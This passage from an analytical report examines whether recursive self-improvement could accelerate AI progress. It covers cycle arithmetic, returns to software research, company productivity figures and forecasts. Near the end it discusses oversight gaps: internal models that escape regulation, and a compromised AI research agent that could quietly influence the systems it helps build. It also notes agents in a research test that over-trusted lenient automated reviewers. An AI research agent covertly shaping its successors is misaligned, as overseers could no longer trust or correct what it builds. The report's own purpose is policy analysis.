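More computation, larger and cleaner datasets, better training methods and more researchers would all have raised these scores even without the cycle. Those researchers also increasingly use AI in their work. Epoch's method can divide progress between training computation and software, but "software" includes algorithms, human data, generated data and distillation, so the method can't isolate the cycle's contribution.

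According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 how the perplexity of its base models had changed over time. It asked other developers to do the same and proposed the measure to help control the pace of AI development. Researchers could use these figures to separate progress in pretraining from progress in later training. The figures would not isolate the effect of the cycle, because a base model may have learned from text that earlier models wrote. To measure that effect, a developer would have to train two models that differ only in whether they were trained on their predecessor's selected answers, and repeat the comparison over several generations.

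## What the cycle implies for the speed of AI progress

Public benchmark records can't separate the cycle's contribution from everything else developers do. But we can use simple arithmetic to work out what the cycle would have to achieve to speed up progress. Its effect on speed depends on the size of the first gain, how long a cycle takes, and how quickly later gains shrink.

### From gains to speed

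Suppose, for illustration, that one cycle improves a model as much as tripling its effective computation. Effective computation is the amount a developer would have needed to get the same improvement with the old methods. If every cycle brings the same gain, effective computation grows 81-fold (3^4) in a year when a cycle takes three months, and 9-fold (3^2) when it takes six.

Let q be the gain ratio on a logarithmic scale, where every tripling counts the same. After n cycles, the total gain is

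3^(1 + q + q² + … + q^(n−1))

If q is 0.5, the exponent approaches 2 without reaching it, so the total stays below 9-fold even if the developer shortens the cycle to a day.

| Gain ratio | After a year of six-month cycles | After a year of three-month cycles | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10-fold | 164-fold | none |
| 1 | 9-fold | 81-fold | none |
| 0.8 | 7.2-fold | 26-fold | 243-fold |
| 0.5 | 5.2-fold | 7.8-fold | 9-fold |

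Halving the cycle time multiplies the first year's total gain by nine if every cycle brings the same gain, but only by 1.5 if each gain is half the previous one. In the small-model experiments, most gains were less than half the previous one, but they were measured in accuracy points, so the ratios don't translate directly into effective computation.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that each tripling of training computation is worth about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 9-fold gain would be worth about 14 points, roughly what the best score has gained each year from all causes together. An 81-fold gain would be worth about 29 points.

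They also cite estimates that all software progress combined reduces the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 3.5 to 10 each year. The cycle is only one part of that progress, so it has probably been worth no more than one or two triplings a year. These estimates rely on poor data for models since 2024 and can't include models that companies haven't released.

### How short a cycle can be

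More chips let a developer run more rollouts at once, but they don't necessarily make a single rollout finish sooner. A model writes tokens one after another, so at 100 tokens a second, a million-token rollout takes almost three hours. If the task involves a laboratory test or a customer's reply, the model has to wait for that too. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that a system can't get good at solving problems without a source of them, and that slow, expensive contact with the real world is the only such source. This is too strong as a general rule, because self-play was enough in Go. It is more convincing for work such as running a company, which nobody can simulate reliably.

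Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts a leading model's training run at about three months. Distillation or reinforcement learning on an existing model can be much quicker, which is one reason to expect the cycle to repeat faster than new base models are released.

The developer also needs new problems once the model has mastered the old ones, and a reliable way to check the answers. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improvement research, reports a study in which verification accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of the cost of self-improvement. Finally, the developer has to test the new model before using it to produce more data, because the model can get worse at other tasks even as its score on the training tasks rises.

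The slowest step soon limits the gain from speeding up the others. In a hypothetical 12-week cycle, rollouts take three weeks, training four, preparing tasks and verifiers three, and evaluation two. If the developer makes rollouts and training ten times faster and nothing else changes, the cycle still takes 5.7 weeks. Anthropic has met a similar problem in its engineering work, where human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder.

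Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a general limit of this kind. He imagines a small extra improvement in AI and asks how much further improvement it brings about in the next generation. His reproduction number, R, divides the strength of that feedback by the rate at which progress gets harder. If R is above 1, the effect of the extra improvement grows, at a rate that can't exceed

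ln(R) / τ

where τ is the time an improvement takes to return as better research. With R = 1.2, the effect can grow by at most 44% a year if τ is six months, or 107% if it is three. More chips and researchers can bring growth closer to this limit, but raising the limit takes a shorter cycle or stronger feedback.

R can be below 1 even when progress is fast, because a company can improve its models quickly by spending more. A steep benchmark chart is therefore weak evidence of compounding. In Burtsev's model, R can rise above 1 for a while and then fall back as the available improvements run out.

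### How research can restart the gains

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed training method. But researchers can change the method, and AI systems now do some of their work. Changes to the method kept scores rising for longer in the text games and raised the estimated ceiling in reinforcement learning. The research loop can therefore raise the gain ratio, or start a new series of gains after the old one has run out.

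Suppose each new method starts a series of cycles in which the first triples effective computation and each later gain is half the one before, on a logarithmic scale. If researchers find one such method a year and a cycle takes three months, effective computation grows 7.8-fold a year. Shortening the cycle to one month raises this only to 9-fold. Finding two methods a year, with three-month cycles, raises it to 27-fold, because each method is then used only for its first two cycles, which give the largest gains. When gains shrink this fast, the rate of new ideas matters much more than the length of the cycle.

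Better training tasks and verifiers could have the same effect as better methods. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers are only beginning to learn how to build good reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with automatic scoring), and that AI systems could help design future ones. If AI systems succeed at this, the cycle would get a steady supply of problems at the right difficulty, which most of the repeated-training experiments lacked. But a model that writes its own tests could build its mistakes into them.

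Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. They show how this unevenness could produce a short "growth spurt". Suppose two necessary processes each take half of a company's computation, and AI reduces the computation needed for one almost to zero. Overall efficiency then only doubles, and it stops rising until somebody improves the other process.

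### Returns to software research

Gains could also compound in the research loop, since better AI can do more research, but each further improvement tends to be harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares these two effects using a standard model of technological progress. It assumes that AI systems can do all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed.

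Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 1.25, one doubling of research makes software about 2.38 times as efficient (2^1.25), so the same chips can do 2.38 times as much research per month. The next doubling of research takes twice as much work, but the AI researchers finish it in 84% of the time the previous one took (2 divided by 2.38). Each later doubling is also quicker than the one before, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, so progress slows down.

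If r stays constant, the growth rate of software efficiency doubles after every

r / (r − 1)

doublings of software efficiency. Forethought's middle estimate is about five doublings, which corresponds to r = 1.25. It thinks the number could be as low as two or higher than ten, so r could be 2 or barely above 1.1. Taken literally, any constant r above 1 makes software infinitely efficient in a finite time. At 1.25, for instance, all the doublings together take only about 6.3 times as long as the first. Forethought points out that some other limit would stop the process before then.

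A historical estimate of r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought cites evidence that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This figure leaves out improvements made after pretraining. The cost of running models of equal ability halved about every 3.6 months, but cheaper hardware and lower profit margins account for some of that. Forethought chose six months as a compromise and concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing.

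Cunningham and colleagues get a lower value of r. They count experimental computation as well as researchers, and estimate that research effort and software efficiency both tripled each year. This makes r equal to 1, the boundary between acceleration and slowdown. If software efficiency doubles every six months, as Forethought estimates, while research effort triples each year, r is 1.26. With values this close to 1, modest errors in the data can change which outcome the model predicts.

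### The effect of retraining

Even if r is above 1, companies can't always use a new training method immediately, because they may have to train a new model with it. Forethought examined whether this delay would stop progress from accelerating. To double the overall pace of progress, a company has to find improvements twice as fast and also finish its training runs in half the time. It can halve the length of a run by using one doubling of training efficiency to save computation instead of making the model more capable.

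So if five doublings would have been enough to double the pace without retraining, the company now needs six, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one would have been enough, it needs two, so retraining slows the fastest scenarios much more. The calculation assumes that a training run can be divided among enough chips to finish it faster.

Forethought also ran a simulation in which full automation arrives suddenly, before training runs have had time to get shorter. At the start, software efficiency doubles roughly every month, about ten times faster than in 2025. The table shows how long each version of the simulation takes to reach infinite efficiency.

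| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run takes 100 days | First run takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Forethought concludes that an acceleration in AI progress is unlikely to run its full course in less than ten months, unless training runs have already become much shorter or companies can make large improvements without retraining from scratch. It describes the work as a rough research note and has limited confidence in the result.

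The second exception matters here because distillation and reinforcement learning can improve a model without a new pretraining run. If the cycle keeps producing large gains from one base model, companies could avoid much of the delay. If the gains run out after two or three rounds, as they did in many of the small experiments, companies will have to go back to pretraining and face the delay again.

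### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Forethought's condition, r above 1, applies only after AI has taken over all the research. Until then, better AI makes research faster by less than a full replacement would. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers to estimate the strength of the feedback:

r × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points gained from better software)

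Progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips only if the result exceeds 1. They set r to 1 and the last number to 6.5, so an extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research effort by about 15% to reach that threshold.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early estimates of how much AI sped up engineers were close to zero. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold increase in productivity from a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Over 16 points, that is 9% per point, compounded, which is below the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it comes from a survey. In a separate survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

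The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rate of software progress. The next table varies that rate across published estimates and keeps the other assumptions, including a tripling of research effort each year.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r | Feedback strength if AI makes staff 4 times as productive | If 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3-fold (Cunningham and colleagues' choice) | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
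| 4-fold (Forethought's estimate) | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 1.18 | 0.59 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1. But these figures average over more than a year of progress, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the feedback has grown stronger. If the whole fourfold increase had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, each point would have been worth 17%, just above their threshold. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, r may be lower than the table assumes.

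The industry could also sustain acceleration even if no single company could do so alone. In Burtsev's model, if each of two companies had a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements, plus 0.4 from what it learned from the other, the combined figure would be 1.1, which is enough to sustain acceleration. Improvements can spread between companies through published research and distillation from a rival's models.

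METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems and employs two of the paper's nine authors, doesn't treat the estimate as reassuring. In a July note on the paper, METR (2026) called the calibration "very loose" and said the authors couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### What the companies' measurements show

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that AI is speeding up the company's work but can't yet design and develop a successor by itself. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a test of research decisions, Mythos Preview chose better than the human researcher 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models.

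The pace of progress rose by much less than the amount of code. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) summarises METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. If AI contributed 80% of the extra year's progress, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years' progress without it, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

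This is the most direct published estimate of the research loop's effect on a leading company. However, Anthropic commissioned it and removed the evidence that METR had found most useful. The estimate also covers only one increase in pace, and a company could double its speed once, as its staff learned to use coding agents, then continue steadily at the new rate.

OpenAI uses an index to test its models on work such as debugging research systems and improving training recipes. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on this index, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI hasn't published all the tasks or their weights. The index measures how well a model does research work today, so a model could score higher without being any better at producing the next improvement.

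Spending on coding agents has risen even faster. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median researcher spending almost nothing per day in February 2026, about $150 in June and about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Researchers presumably find the agents useful, but the chart doesn't measure how much the researchers discovered.

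Independent tests suggest that judgement is still a weak point. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a test in which agents had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished research paper. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but the papers' authors graded the two results 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents kept following unpromising ideas and gave too much weight to the most lenient of their automated reviewers. Two papers are a small sample, but a cycle in which models judge open-ended work would depend on the same judgement.

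Other systems have made repeated improvements to themselves. Huxiu reports that one, AIDE², worked unattended for eight days and found seven successive improvements to the software around its model. The run didn't show that later versions were better at finding improvements, which compounding would require. In another experiment, a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own parameters and improved over eight consecutive rounds, gaining 6.6 points on unfamiliar mathematics problems, but smaller models gained nothing or got worse. Wen's 2026 review of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, found that systems could keep useful changes and sometimes get better at producing them, but that no study had yet established reliable acceleration.

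### Where the fast and slow forecasts disagree

Some of the boldest forecasts assume that the research loop will soon need no people. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. Participants in a pilot study from August 2025 were more cautious about a different question, whether the growth rate of effective computation would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, gave it 8%.

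A major disagreement is over whether AI systems doing research would run out of chips for experiments. If a clever researcher can learn more from fewer experiments, a company with millions of these systems could advance quickly on the chips it already has. But most of them would be waiting for chips if each idea needs a large trial run. Cunningham and colleagues found no conclusive evidence either way. They suggest asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

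Some improvements may also work only in larger models. To show what this could mean, Cunningham and colleagues use a simple formula in which ability is

min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. If T stays at 10, improving A from 5 to 10 raises ability from 50 to 100, but improving A to 1,000 adds nothing more. The research loop would then stall until the company got more chips. They give this as an extreme case, and note that researchers may have found methods suited to large models simply because they were building large models.

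Forecasters also disagree about how far the gains would spread. Algorithms, software and mathematics are relatively easy to check, so the cycle and the research loop could both advance quickly there while other work progresses more slowly. In *AI 2027*, models learn to judge subjective work, which removes the difficulty of checking it. Reed expects that difficulty to remain, so he doesn't think automating AI research would by itself produce a system that is superhuman at everything. A fast but narrow acceleration could still spread, for example if AI researchers found a way for models to learn new tasks from very little data.

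Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because its trends haven't flattened. That is weak evidence, since a curve can look almost straight until shortly before it levels off. The evidence for the forecast of slow progress is also weak, because most of the experiments with clearly shrinking gains used small models and fixed sets of problems. A leading company can change its methods and problems between rounds, so those results are better evidence about repeating one method than about how fast such a company could progress.

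### Progress inside training

Outsiders may not find out quickly which forecast is right. In his essay for Forethought, Ord points out that if companies use amplified models mainly to train better ones, their strongest systems can improve a long way before anyone outside sees them. Such training would exceed the computation threshold in the European Union's AI Act, but Ord reads the Act as requiring oversight only once the company deploys the model. A company that sold access to small distilled models and kept its best one private, as Gwern imagined, could develop that model without this oversight for a long time.

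Ord expects that if companies used new systems only internally, policymakers and the public would see less reason to prepare because they couldn't try the systems, and the eventual release would come as a bigger shock. They also couldn't tell whether emergency measures were necessary. He therefore recommends requiring companies to disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans for greater ones. Forethought's work on automated research leads to a similar proposal, that somebody evaluate the most powerful systems companies use internally. If software alone can make models much more capable, rules based on the amount of hardware won't cover those gains.

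Companies already publish some figures, but irregularly, and they choose what to disclose and how. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting on how much research AI does, how much computation it directs, or how many improvements come from its ideas. The paper adds that this information matters for security, because AI research agents inside a company have access to its code, data and models, and anyone who compromised one could quietly influence the systems it helps to build.

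Even outside evaluators can't always publish what they learn. Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's assessment because it might help other companies develop similar techniques. That risk is a reasonable objection to publishing a training method, but a much weaker objection to publishing the results. A company could report how long each round took and how much its best internal model improved on a fixed set of private tests, without describing how it trained the model. Regulators could then calculate the gain ratio while the cycle was still running.
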